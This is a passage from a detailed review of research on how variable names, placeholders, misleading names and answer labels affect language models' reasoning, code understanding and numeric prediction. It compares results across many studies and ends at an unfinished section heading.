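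*Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (Puerto, Tutek and colleagues, 2024) studies questions whose answers depend on conditions, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. The model first translates the question and a document into code, keeping each original sentence as a comment, then reads the result and answers in plain English. For example, a sentence about asylum becomes `if left_country_and_fear_persecution:` followed by `eligible_for_asylum = True`. In the anonymous version, these two variables are named `var_1` and `var_2`.

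They compared the anonymous version with two others. One replaced the code with code from an unrelated question, so that the comment about asylum came before variables about housing benefit. The other kept the code and deleted the comments. The table shows how GPT-3.5's F1 score changed in each case. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The ConditionalQA questions are about public policy, and the BoardgameQA puzzles have conflicting rules and need one, two or three steps of reasoning.

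| Dataset | Anonymous names | Unrelated code | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA, yes/no questions | −2.9 | −2.7 | −14.0 |
| BoardgameQA, one step | −6.6 | −7.4 | −16.7 |
| BoardgameQA, two steps | −4.8 | −9.2 | −16.2 |
| BoardgameQA, three steps | −4.0 | −9.8 | −5.2 |

Anonymous names lowered every score, but not by much compared with the gain from using code. In the main experiment, code prompts beat plain text by about 15, 22 and 16 points on the three BoardgameQA sets, and at least half of each gain remained without meaningful names. Deleting the comments usually lowered scores far more, as expected, since the comments contain the rules.

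The losses from anonymous names are also uncertain. Puerto and colleagues ran each altered prompt only once. When they ran the unaltered code prompt with two different sets of exemplars, the scores on the two-step and three-step puzzles had standard deviations of 4.1 and 2.7 points, not far below the losses from renaming. Results from two smaller models are more erratic. Anonymous names changed Mistral 7B's scores on the one-, two- and three-step BoardgameQA puzzles by −0.5, −7.2 and −4.5 points, and Mixtral's by +0.2, −16.6 and +1.3. There is no obvious reason why Mixtral would need names only for two-step puzzles, so the 16.6-point loss is probably at least partly noise.

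The unrelated code resembles a swapped-name test because its variable names are meaningful but describe the wrong things. But its logic is also wrong, so its larger losses on the harder puzzles don't show that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. Puerto and colleagues suggest the model may have identified the code as irrelevant and relied on the comments instead.

### Greek letters in place of numbers

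An experiment on reasoning steps in prose seems at first to contradict the maths results. *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) replaced the numbers in its exemplars with Greek letters. In one exemplar, a boy called Shawn started with α toys, got β from each parent for Christmas and ended up with π. The accuracy of Google's PaLM-62B on GSM8K fell from 27.4% to 25.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Without any reasoning steps, the model scored 10.1%.

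But this test replaced the numbers, and the exemplars still described α as a number of toys, whereas Olivia's program kept the numbers and replaced the words with letters. PaLM also didn't have to reason in Greek letters itself. The test questions had ordinary numbers, and an answer of π would have been wrong, so it must have gone back to real numbers by the end of its steps.

When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the words instead, accuracy fell much further, to 16.6%. The question was about Shawn's toys but the reasoning was about Teddy's cookies, with the numbers unchanged. PaLM reproduced this mismatch from the exemplars, writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. This test is the closest of these to swapping names, because the words in the steps are meaningful but don't match the things they stand for. The drop suggests that the steps helped partly by repeating the question's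 own words.

On other tasks, the results depended on what the symbols were. When the researchers asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, replacing the activity in each exemplar with the word ACTIVITY lowered accuracy only from 93.7% to 92.1%. Replacing the athlete as well lowered it to 53.0%, below the 71.1% that PaLM scored without reasoning steps. With both gone, the exemplars no longer showed how to connect a person to a sport. Using a placeholder for every date lowered accuracy on date questions by about 8 points, while using Greek letters in the number-sorting task did not lower accuracy. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the exact symbols are mostly immaterial, which holds for the numbers in maths problems but is too broad for the sports and date questions.

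### Examples for writing software

The most recent evidence comes from ordinary programming, where the code is the answer and not a step towards it. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) put code examples in the prompt, removed one feature of the examples at a time, and measured how often the model's own code was correct. They used 362 problems in Python and Java from LeetCode, a site for practising programming puzzles, and 1,427 Python tasks from DevEval, a benchmark based on real software projects.

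They sorted the features into naming (of variables and functions), formatting (such as indentation and line breaks) and implementation (the choice between different ways of writing the same operation). As far as possible, the altered examples did the same thing as the originals. Removing descriptive variable names lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, far more than changes to formatting or implementation did.

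For the LeetCode problems, the researchers used their "ground-truth" setting, in which the example is a correct solution to the same problem the model has to solve. Renaming the variables leaves the solution correct, so a model that could follow or copy it should have done just as well. Any loss means the model failed to use a correct answer already in its prompt. However, the 30-point drop is the largest they report, and a typical drop may be much smaller.

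They also compared symbols in a fixed order, short and precise names, needlessly long names, and common words that gave the wrong idea. Clear meaning mattered more than length or following the usual conventions, and misleading names could do serious harm, especially in Python. The finding about length makes it less plausible that longer names helped in the earlier experiments just by giving the model more computation. They might have done so because a name such as `money_initial` takes up more tokens than `a`, and a model does some computation for every token it processes. Wei and colleagues' 2022 finding that writing a row of dots before the answer didn't help also makes this explanation less plausible.

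Names make a smaller difference when a model learns from them in training. In *CoinMath*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four small models on 26,000 maths questions with solutions in code, once with descriptive names and once with obscure ones. The models trained on descriptive names averaged 1.4 to 1.9 points higher across four maths tests. The rest of each solution stayed the same, including any comments, so the models trained on obscure names may still have had descriptions to learn from. They also had thousands of examples, compared with a handful in a prompt.

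### The results side by side

The table leaves out edits that altered the code's logic or removed the original problem. Score changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Task | Model | Change of name | Code run? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Maths problems | code-davinci-002 | Single letters | Yes | −12.8 |
| Gao and colleagues | Maths problems | code-davinci-002 | Single letters, comments added | Yes | −2.8 |
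| Gao and colleagues | Colored Objects; Date | code-davinci-002 | Random characters, comments deleted | Yes | More than −8.8; more than −11.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | GSM8K; FinQA; SVAMP | code-davinci-002 | Single letters | Yes | −11.4; −2.9; −1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Missing event; new ending | code-davinci-002 | `functionA` and so on | No | −0.3; −0.3 (BERTScore) |
| Puerto and colleagues | BoardgameQA | GPT-3.5 | `var_1` and so on | No | −4.0 to −6.6 (F1) |
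| Puerto and colleagues | BoardgameQA | Mistral 7B; Mixtral | `var_1` and so on | No | −7.2 to −0.5; −16.6 to +1.3 (F1) |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | GSM8K | PaLM-62B | Greek letters for numbers | No code | −1.7 |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | GSM8K | PaLM-62B | Different people and objects | No code | −10.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Programming | Various | Descriptive names removed | Yes, to check it | Up to −30 |
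| Wei and colleagues, *CoinMath* | Four maths tests | Four small models | Obscure names in training data | Yes | −1.4 to −1.9 on average |

Whether anyone ran the code doesn't explain why the losses differ, although a model without an interpreter has more chances to make mistakes. The losses with an interpreter range from about 1 point to more than 12, and the smallest losses are from stories written as code that nobody ran.

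The presence or absence of other descriptions explains more. Names mattered a lot on GSM8K when they were the only words in the program. They mattered less when comments described the same things, as in the third version of Olivia's program, the stories and probably the *CoinMath* training data. The length of the calculation also matters, since accuracy on SVAMP, where the calculations are shorter, barely fell even without comments. A reasonable guess is that models rely on a variable's name when they need to know what it holds and nothing nearby describes it.

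The guess has weaknesses. Only Gao and colleagues test the effect of comments within a single experiment; the other comparisons are between studies that differ in task, model and scoring. Mixtral's loss of 16.6 points doesn't fit the guess, unless it is noise. The drops in programming tasks may not fit either, because a correct solution with uninformative names still shows what to do, and the same prompt describes the problem.

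Most of these results are out of date. They come from Codex, PaLM-62B and GPT-3.5, models from 2022 and 2023 that didn't work through a problem at length unless the prompt led them to. GSM8K has also become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 72.9% on it after fine-tuning on descriptive names, slightly higher than Codex scored with names like `money_spent` in either of the 2022 studies. A current frontier model would probably solve Olivia's problem whatever the variables were called, so scores on such problems would be too close to the maximum to show whether names matter. The programming study, published in October 2026, is better evidence that names can still matter, although it measures how well models use someone else's code, not how they keep track of their own reasoning.

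## How do names change what a model makes of code or data it is given?

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a function whose variable names came from an unrelated program, then asked which of two descriptions matched the code. One model chose the unrelated program's description almost half the time. In the prompts described so far, models learned names from exemplars and used them in their own steps. Here the model interprets an existing program or table of numbers, and a misleading name can lead it to a particular wrong answer.

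### Borrowed names

The Face/Off test changes a program's names, but not its behaviour, in three ways. Perturbative naming replaces each name with one of similar meaning. Anonymous naming uses placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`. Confusing naming uses names from another randomly chosen program, so they are meaningful but wrong. Shen and colleagues renamed only what the code itself defines. They kept the names of external functions because, as with `is_fruit` in Chain of Code, the name may be the only clue to what the function does.

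Most of the tasks used 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source functions with their documentation. Models had to judge whether a description matched a function, find the right function for a description, or summarise a function in one sentence. The completion task had them finish half-written Python functions from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, without seeing the problem's description.

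| Task | Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description match? | GPT-3.5 | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Which of two descriptions fits? | GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | – | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | – | 98.6 | 73.3 |
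| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | – | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | – | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| Complete the function | GPT-3.5 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Find the function | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
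| | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last task. There a model earns 100 for ranking the right function first, 50 for ranking it second, 33 for third and so on. (Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-3.5's score for matching with placeholders is 71.5 instead of 67.6.)

Borrowed names gave the lowest score in every row. In the matching task, most errors were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-3.5 accepted 57% of correct descriptions with the original names and only 15% with borrowed ones. It could have rejected them because the borrowed names misled it, or just because the helpful original names were gone.

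Asking the model to choose between two descriptions separates these explanations, because the wrong description is of the program the names came from. With placeholders, three of the four models still chose correctly at least 98.6% of the time, so the code alone was enough to identify the right description. Yet borrowed names misled the same three models into choosing the wrong description for roughly a quarter of the functions.

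When a function had names borrowed from another program, its summary was also more similar to that program's description than to a random one, though it was still closer to the correct description. For the four large models, scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, fell from between 17.8 and 19.9 to between 12.8 and 14.6. But a ROUGE-L score is weak evidence of whether a model understood the code. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of the original code, GPT-3.5's summaries scored 15.0, the same as for intact code with placeholders.

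One completion shows how a misleading name can lead to an error. The original function calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean, and its first line is `mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`. With borrowed names, the function was called `even_odd_count` and the line became `even_count = sum(num) / len(num)`. GPT-3.5 continued by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference, although the given line calculates an average.

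Completing a function is a less conclusive test than choosing a description, because a half-written function can be finished in many ways. If it starts by taking an average, for example, a programmer would reasonably use its name as a guide to what comes next. The high scores with placeholder names are therefore a little suspicious. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89% of the functions correctly with neither a description nor meaningful names, but it may have recognised some of them, since HumanEval has been public since 2021.

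Function names mattered more than variable names. When the researchers changed a single name, summaries scored 16.8 on average if it was the function's name, 18.5 if it was an input's name and 19.0 if it was another variable's name. The function's name usually appeared only once, so the number of changed words doesn't explain the difference. It probably also gives the most information about what the whole function does.

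### When names made little difference, and attempts to reduce their effect

Names had almost no effect when Shen and colleagues asked models about a variable's type, for example whether it holds a number, a piece of text or a list. They selected 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code and replaced each name with a placeholder or with the name of a variable of a different type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini did slightly better with misleading names (84.9%) than with the original ones (82.6%).

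The researchers conclude that names matter less when the nearby code is enough to determine the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the code was also enough for most models to choose between two descriptions. The type question may be easier because a single line such as `x = []` often answers it, while working out what a function is for requires combining several lines. The type test was also milder because it changed only one name at a time.

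Shen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of misleading names on summaries. For the large models, they added examples with altered names and correct answers to the prompt. They also tried warning the model that the names might be wrong and having it replace them with neutral ones first. Several scores improved, but none matched the scores with the original names. Matching those is nearly impossible, because ignoring a misleading name doesn't recover the right one, so the score with placeholders is a fairer goal.

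The researchers fine-tuned small models on code with placeholders, so that names carried almost no information during training. One of them, CodeT5, then scored 19.2 on code with placeholders and 15.0 on code with borrowed names, compared with 16.8 and 11.7 when trained on ordinary code. Misleading names still lowered its score by about 4 points relative to placeholders. Its score on ordinary code fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

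Face/Off is from September 2026, but the four large models it tests are from 2024. Its results are good evidence that those models followed misleading names, but weaker evidence about current models.

### What a program is for, and what it prints

In October 2025, Le and colleagues asked somewhat newer models what a program is for and what it will print. Names often help convey a program's purpose, but they don't affect its output.

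The test of purpose had the models summarise Python classes (bundles of related data and functions) from the ClassEval benchmark. One class implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. When the names were removed, it described updates to a grid line by line, without mentioning a game. GPT-4o also judged all the summaries. Removing the names lowered its scores for whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 for its own summaries and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3's, with Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick in between.

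Part of this loss was unavoidable, since you can't tell that a grid is a minefield from code that adds numbers to it. A summary could describe the code accurately and still lose marks for leaving out the word "Minesweeper". On LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to competition problems, renaming changed the same models' scores by between −5.6 and +0.7 points. The variable names there were typically two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming removed much less meaning.

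To test output prediction, Le and colleagues chose 37 complicated programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and told the models to work through them step by step. The table shows the loss in accuracy for each of four kinds of new name, averaged across the four models.

| New names | Example | ClassEval, loss in points | LiveCodeBench, loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | `var1` | 3.7 | 7.0 |
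| Look-alikes | Long strings of nearly identical characters | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Words from another field | `adrenaline_fd` | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds | 4.0 | 3.2 |

All four kinds of new name lowered the averages. The individual results are noisy, especially for ClassEval, where one program accounts for 2.7 points. Still, misleading names did not do much more harm than placeholders on either benchmark, whereas in Face/Off they did. A name like `compute_max` gives a false idea of a function's purpose, but a model that traces the code line by line may rely on that idea less.

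The losses on LiveCodeBench are odd because the names in its programs had little meaning to begin with. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help models recall published programs along with their outputs. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs that should produce different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o did this for 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

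DeepSeek V3 never gave an old LiveCodeBench output, and placeholders lowered its score there by only 0.7 points, compared with 7.4 for GPT-4o and 14.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the memory explanation, although the pattern covers very few models. If that explanation is right, some of what looks like reliance on a name's meaning is recognition of familiar text, which sufficiently unusual names would disrupt regardless of their meaning.

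### Is a misleading name worse than a meaningless one?

Two studies from 2023 seem to conflict. Random strings did more harm than shuffled names in one and less in the other.

Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, changed the variable names in the wording of beginners' programming problems and had Codex write a program for each problem. Random strings of about 30 characters lowered its success rate from 54.9% to 34.0%. Shuffling the names within a problem, so that `H` might stand for the width and `W` for the height, lowered it from 52.0% to 32.8%. Plain letters such as `a` and `b` lowered it less, from 54.6% to 42.0%.

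Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, tested GraphCodeBERT, a much smaller model that reads code but doesn't write it. When they replaced every name in Java programs, its score for finding the function that fits a description fell from 70.4 to 17.4 with random strings and 17.0 with shuffled names. Its score for deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing fell from 94.9 to 86.8 with random strings and 84.8 with shuffled names.

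The disagreement may not be real. Shirafuji and colleagues used only ten problems for random strings and nine for shuffled names, so a gap of about one percentage point in the relative fall means very little. In Wang and colleagues' tests, most gaps were below one point, and one was in the opposite direction. Both studies show that each kind of name harms performance, but neither is good evidence about which is worse.

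There are nevertheless reasons the order might differ. Codex had to write programs, and the random strings were hard to copy because each took up about 20 tokens. It used the given names in 73% of its programs when they were the originals, but in only 10% when they were random strings. GraphCodeBERT never had to reproduce a name, so long strings should have handicapped it less.

Some of the misleading names were also more misleading than others. An `H` that stands for the width is only mildly confusing when the problem says that it does. Wang and colleagues' shuffling could turn `bubble_sort` into `aes_encryption`, which suggests a different program to a model that is matching code with descriptions. However, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GraphCodeBERT for each kind of renaming, so each copy could learn that the names were unreliable. Codex had no such training. The fine-tuning probably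 made misleading names less harmful to GraphCodeBERT.

The later studies suggest that the ranking depends on which meaningless names researchers choose. Placeholders such as `var0` are short, familiar and easy to tell apart, and in Face/Off they did less harm than borrowed names. Look-alike names are hard to distinguish, and in Le and colleagues' output tests they did more harm than misleading names in six of eight comparisons. A model can confuse variables with one another as well as lose track of what they mean. Invented words such as `wug` probably fall between placeholders and look-alike names, so the grammar task can't settle the ranking either.

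### Are the errors confident ones?

A misleading name could be especially harmful if it leads a model to give a wrong answer with confidence. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (June 2026) looked for such errors and compared models with people. In an earlier study, 50 computer science students had tried to predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same functions to seven small models, with new names in some versions and a scrambled order of execution in others.

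The most accurate model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. It got 63.8% right with the original names and 64.2% with meaningless ones, but only 51.8% with misleading ones. Most of the loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%. The students' accuracy hardly changed across the three kinds of names (40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%).

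Students who described themselves as experts did better with misleading names, getting 55.6% right instead of 40.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that experts rely less on names, and note that no model showed the same pattern. But the percentages correspond to about 15 right answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, too few to rule out chance.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen studied confident errors using a larger set of 50 problems and nine models. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. An error counted as confident if this value was at least one standard deviation above the average for the same model under the same conditions. For answers given under misleading names, they then examined how far the new names' meanings were from the originals and how much of the model's uncertainty fell on the names.

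| Answers given under misleading names | Number | Correct | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both features | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Top fifth for distance in meaning | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Top fifth for uncertainty on names | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| Top fifth for both | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

The figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that misleading names cause confident errors only when both features are present. The rate of confident errors was already 8.4% among answers with high uncertainty on the names. The 10.0% rate for both features is just 8 of 80 answers, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 18%. The drop in accuracy to 21.3% is more convincing, although it also comes from only 80 answers.

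Another of their results suggests that misleading names don't generally make the model more confident in its wrong answers. Compared with meaningless names, they lowered that confidence on 26 of the 50 problems and raised it on 24. The study shows that misleading names can lower accuracy, but leaves open whether they cause the kind of confident misreading that the researchers expected from people.

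### Does written reasoning help?

Changing names can still lower a model's accuracy when it reasons in writing, although the reasoning might help it check a name against what the code does. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in the June study reasoned at length but still lost 12 points to misleading names. Its accuracy collapsed when the prompt allowed only a short answer. Le and colleagues also told models to think step by step in their output tests, and renaming still lowered most scores.

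In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (April 2026), Liu, Song and colleagues tested how changing the wording of a programming task affected models' answers with and without a chain of thought. They altered the task's description with typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases but left variable names alone, so their evidence on names is indirect. A chain of thought did not consistently make the models more accurate or less sensitive to these changes. Whether it helped depended on the model, the task and the kind of change.

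A model's reasoning can also be sensitive to wording. In one example, irregular capital letters in the description of a scheduling problem led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to a different plan. It sorted all the tasks by processing time when given the original text, but with the altered text it simulated a clock and chose among the tasks available at each moment. A misleading name could presumably have a similar effect early in a chain of thought, and later steps would then build on the mistake.

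These results, mostly from small or older models, show that asking a model to work in steps doesn't reliably protect against bad names. But none of the tests gave a 2026 frontier model plenty of time to reason about a program with misleading names.

### When a name supplies real knowledge

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) studied a case in which attention to names is useful, although it has mostly looked like a weakness so far. In its tests, five language models predicted a number from a few others, such as the strength of a structural part from its dimensions. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, all much newer than those in Face/Off.

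The researchers used 20 datasets from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and biomedicine. Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 examples, followed by a new case. Some prompts included the name of each quantity, and others gave only the numbers. The researchers measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

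With no examples, names raised the median *R*² from −13.4 to −0.335, still a poor result. With five examples, they raised it by 0.343, to about 0.35. All five models improved, by between 0.25 and 0.51, and accuracy rose in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. The benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, falling to 0.04 with 100 examples.

Names helped because they matched the numbers, as the researchers showed by breaking that match in several ways with five examples in the prompt.

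| Names in the prompt | Gain in *R*² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with each quantity multiplied by an arbitrary factor | 0.234 |
| Correct names for the dataset, attached to the wrong quantities | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Shuffled names did not work nearly as well as correct ones, which suggests that meaningful words did more than make the prompt look familiar. Names still helped when the scales were altered, so the models also used more than a sense of how large each quantity should be. Meaningful names for the input quantities accounted for most of the gain, adding 0.334 by themselves. Telling the models to treat the names as informative added only 0.014, so they were already doing so. Extended reasoning brought no substantial improvement, though most models had a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens.

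The names gave the models an advantage over methods that learn only from the numbers. With five examples, the language models' median *R*² ranged from 0.177 to 0.429, while the three best conventional methods scored between −0.066 and 0.015. With 100 examples, the two groups were about equal. The advantage also held on the six datasets released after all five models' training data ended, so memorization alone can't explain it.

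### Names against examples

In ordinary data, names and examples agree, which makes it hard to tell which of them a model is using. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 tasks from textbook formulas in which the examples left out one crucial fact. One task is about how far a rectangular beam bends under a load. The bending is proportional to 1/(width × depth³), so doubling the width halves it, while doubling the depth reduces it to an eighth. In every example, the width and depth were equal, so only the column names could show which column was the depth.

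The test cases had unequal values. The researchers asked for a prediction ŷ(*u*, *v*), then exchanged the two values and asked again. They compared the predictions with the true formula *f* using this score:

*T* = log[ŷ(*u*, *v*) / ŷ(*v*, *u*)] / log[*f*(*u*, *v*) / *f*(*v*, *u*)]

A beam bends a quarter as much when it is 100 units wide and 200 deep as when it is 200 wide and 100 deep. A model that predicts this ratio of 1/4 gets *T* = 1, and one that predicts equal bending gets *T* = 0. A model that swaps width and depth predicts a ratio of 4 and gets *T* = −1.

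Median scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across formula types with the correct names, and were 0 with neutral descriptions. Swapping the two names made the median negative, and in 68.6% of individual comparisons the score changed from positive to negative, as expected. The numbers in the examples were the same each time, so the models must have taken the missing fact from the names.

Ma and colleagues then replaced some or all of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. Without meaningful names, replacing all five examples moved the median score from 0 to −0.86, so the models could learn the unusual relation from the numbers. With names, the score moved from 0.89 to only −0.24, so the names still had some influence even when every example contradicted them.

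The researchers compare this with Bayesian updating, in which a person revises an initial belief, called a prior, as evidence comes in. In their formula, after *k* contradicting examples, a model gives the relation implied by the names a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *kb*)), where *a* is the strength of the initial belief and *b* is the weight of each example. Suppose the names make the textbook relation 16 times as likely as the reverse, and each contradicting example halves those odds. After four examples, the two relations are equally likely, and a fifth makes the reverse more likely.

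They fitted the formula to prompts with up to 5 contradicting examples out of 20, then used it to predict the influence of the names with 8, 12, 16 and 20 contradicting examples. For four of the five models, the correlations between predictions and results ranged from 0.870 to 0.997. These correlations give the formula only limited support, because each covers just four points on a falling curve, and many other formulas would also predict a fall. The experiments do show that the models weighed names against evidence, whether or not they followed this exact rule.

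Relying on names is reasonable in these tasks because the evidence is incomplete and names are usually right. In the Face/Off choice between two descriptions, by contrast, the models had the whole program, and most could identify it without meaningful names. Both results could come from a habit of trusting names, which models may learn from ordinary code and data. That habit would help when names fill a gap and hurt when they are wrong.

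Models also differ in how much they rely on names. With five examples in the prompt, Ma and colleagues found that the share of each prediction that came from the names instead of the examples ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. When 20 examples left the roles of the two quantities unclear, Gemini's predictions were off by 17% and DeepSeek's by 46%. But a model that relies on names as heavily as Gemini would also take longer to detect a measurement that really did differ from the textbook.

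## How can a model use a name that means nothing, and do stronger models do it better?

A model can infer what `wug` stands for if the exemplars always use it for the same thing and rule out other readings. Suppose the first exemplar is the question about Dana, where a notebook costs 4 dollars and Dana buys 6, and the program begins `wug = 4` and `dax = 6`. `wug` could be the price, but it could also be the first number in the question, or the smaller one. In a second exemplar, Omar buys 3 pens at 5 dollars each, and the program begins `wug = 5` and `dax = 3`. Of these readings, only the price fits both exemplars. When the model writes `wug =` for a new question, it is then most likely to write a price next.

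The model also has to retrieve a variable's value when it uses the name later. Two lines later it writes `blick = wug * dax`, and if no interpreter runs the code, the answer depends on the model retrieving the right two numbers. A model could learn the role of `wug` and still fail to retrieve its value. Most of the evidence on learning roles comes from experiments with answer labels, while the most detailed evidence on retrieval comes from a small model trained on artificial programs.

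### A toy model of learning a name

A formula with invented numbers can illustrate how exemplars might make up for a name's missing or misleading meaning. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−*L*)), so 0 means 50%. The toy model is:

log-odds of using the name correctly = *w* + *k* × *e*

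Here *w* is the help or harm from the word's ordinary meaning, *k* is the number of exemplars, and *e* is the evidence from each exemplar. In the table, *e* is 0.5.

| Exemplars (*k*) | Meaningful name (*w* = 2) | Nonce name (*w* = 0) | Swapped name (*w* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

Ma and colleagues' formula in the previous section has the same form, except that their exemplars contradicted the names.

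If real models behave like this, names should matter most when exemplars are few. A nonce name lowers accuracy by 22 points with two exemplars and by less than 2 points with eight. Enough exemplars should also overcome a misleading name, although reaching the same accuracy takes eight more exemplars with a swapped name than with a meaningful one. A model could handle nonce names well either because it learns more from each exemplar or because it never relied much on what the names mean.

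An exemplar can also provide no evidence. In the grammar task, for example, no number of ambiguous exemplars could show which auxiliary `wug` meant. In the toy model, swapped names also rank below nonce names, but the grammar scores were too uncertain to confirm or contradict this.

### What happens when answer labels change

Researchers have tested ideas like these much more often on answer labels than on variable names. In a typical task, each exemplar pairs a film review with the label "positive" or "negative". Replacing the labels with `foo` and `bar` resembles using nonsense variable names, and exchanging "positive" and "negative" resembles swapping variable names. The comparison is imperfect because a label is the answer itself, while a variable name is only used in the steps towards it.

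In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave each exemplar a label chosen at random from the real ones. They tested models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. With 16 exemplars, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the exemplars mainly showed which labels were available, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer.

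In the toy model, random labels reduce *e* to zero and leave *w* unchanged. The models had already learned what "positive" means, so they could do without correct exemplars. They have no prior meaning for `wug`, so this result can't show whether a model could learn one.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested a model's ability to recognise a familiar task separately from its ability to learn a new link between inputs and labels. They measured recognition with random labels, which left no link to learn. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, and assigned these afresh for every prompt.

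Even models with 350 million parameters recognised tasks better than chance. Larger models and more exemplars did little to improve recognition, but they did improve learning. With 16 exemplars, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with meaningless labels as with real ones. Numbers and letters worked better than symbols such as `@` and `#`, perhaps because they are more common as labels in training text. A familiar placeholder such as `var1` might have the same advantage over `wug`.

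Flipped labels are a harder test because the word's meaning contradicts how the exemplars use it. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the exemplars but scored the answers against the original ones, so a model that followed the exemplars perfectly would score close to zero. With 16 exemplars per class, flipping the labels lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the exemplars. Small models barely changed their answers.

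The same researchers also tried `foo` and `bar` as labels. On two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and detecting hate speech, two earlier Codex models did no better than chance, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. That model had lost 21 points with names like `wug` and `dax` in the grammar task, but it could evidently learn meaningless labels under better conditions. Here it had 16 exemplars instead of eight, and they showed clearly what each label meant.

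Jerry Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to override a word's meaning to model size, but not all of their evidence clearly supports this. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, yet its accuracy fell only to chance when the labels were flipped. They counted it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes their conclusion partly circular. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the Codex models or of text-davinci-002. The three versions of Google's PaLM are the best evidence because they differed only in size.

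### Is it really a matter of size?

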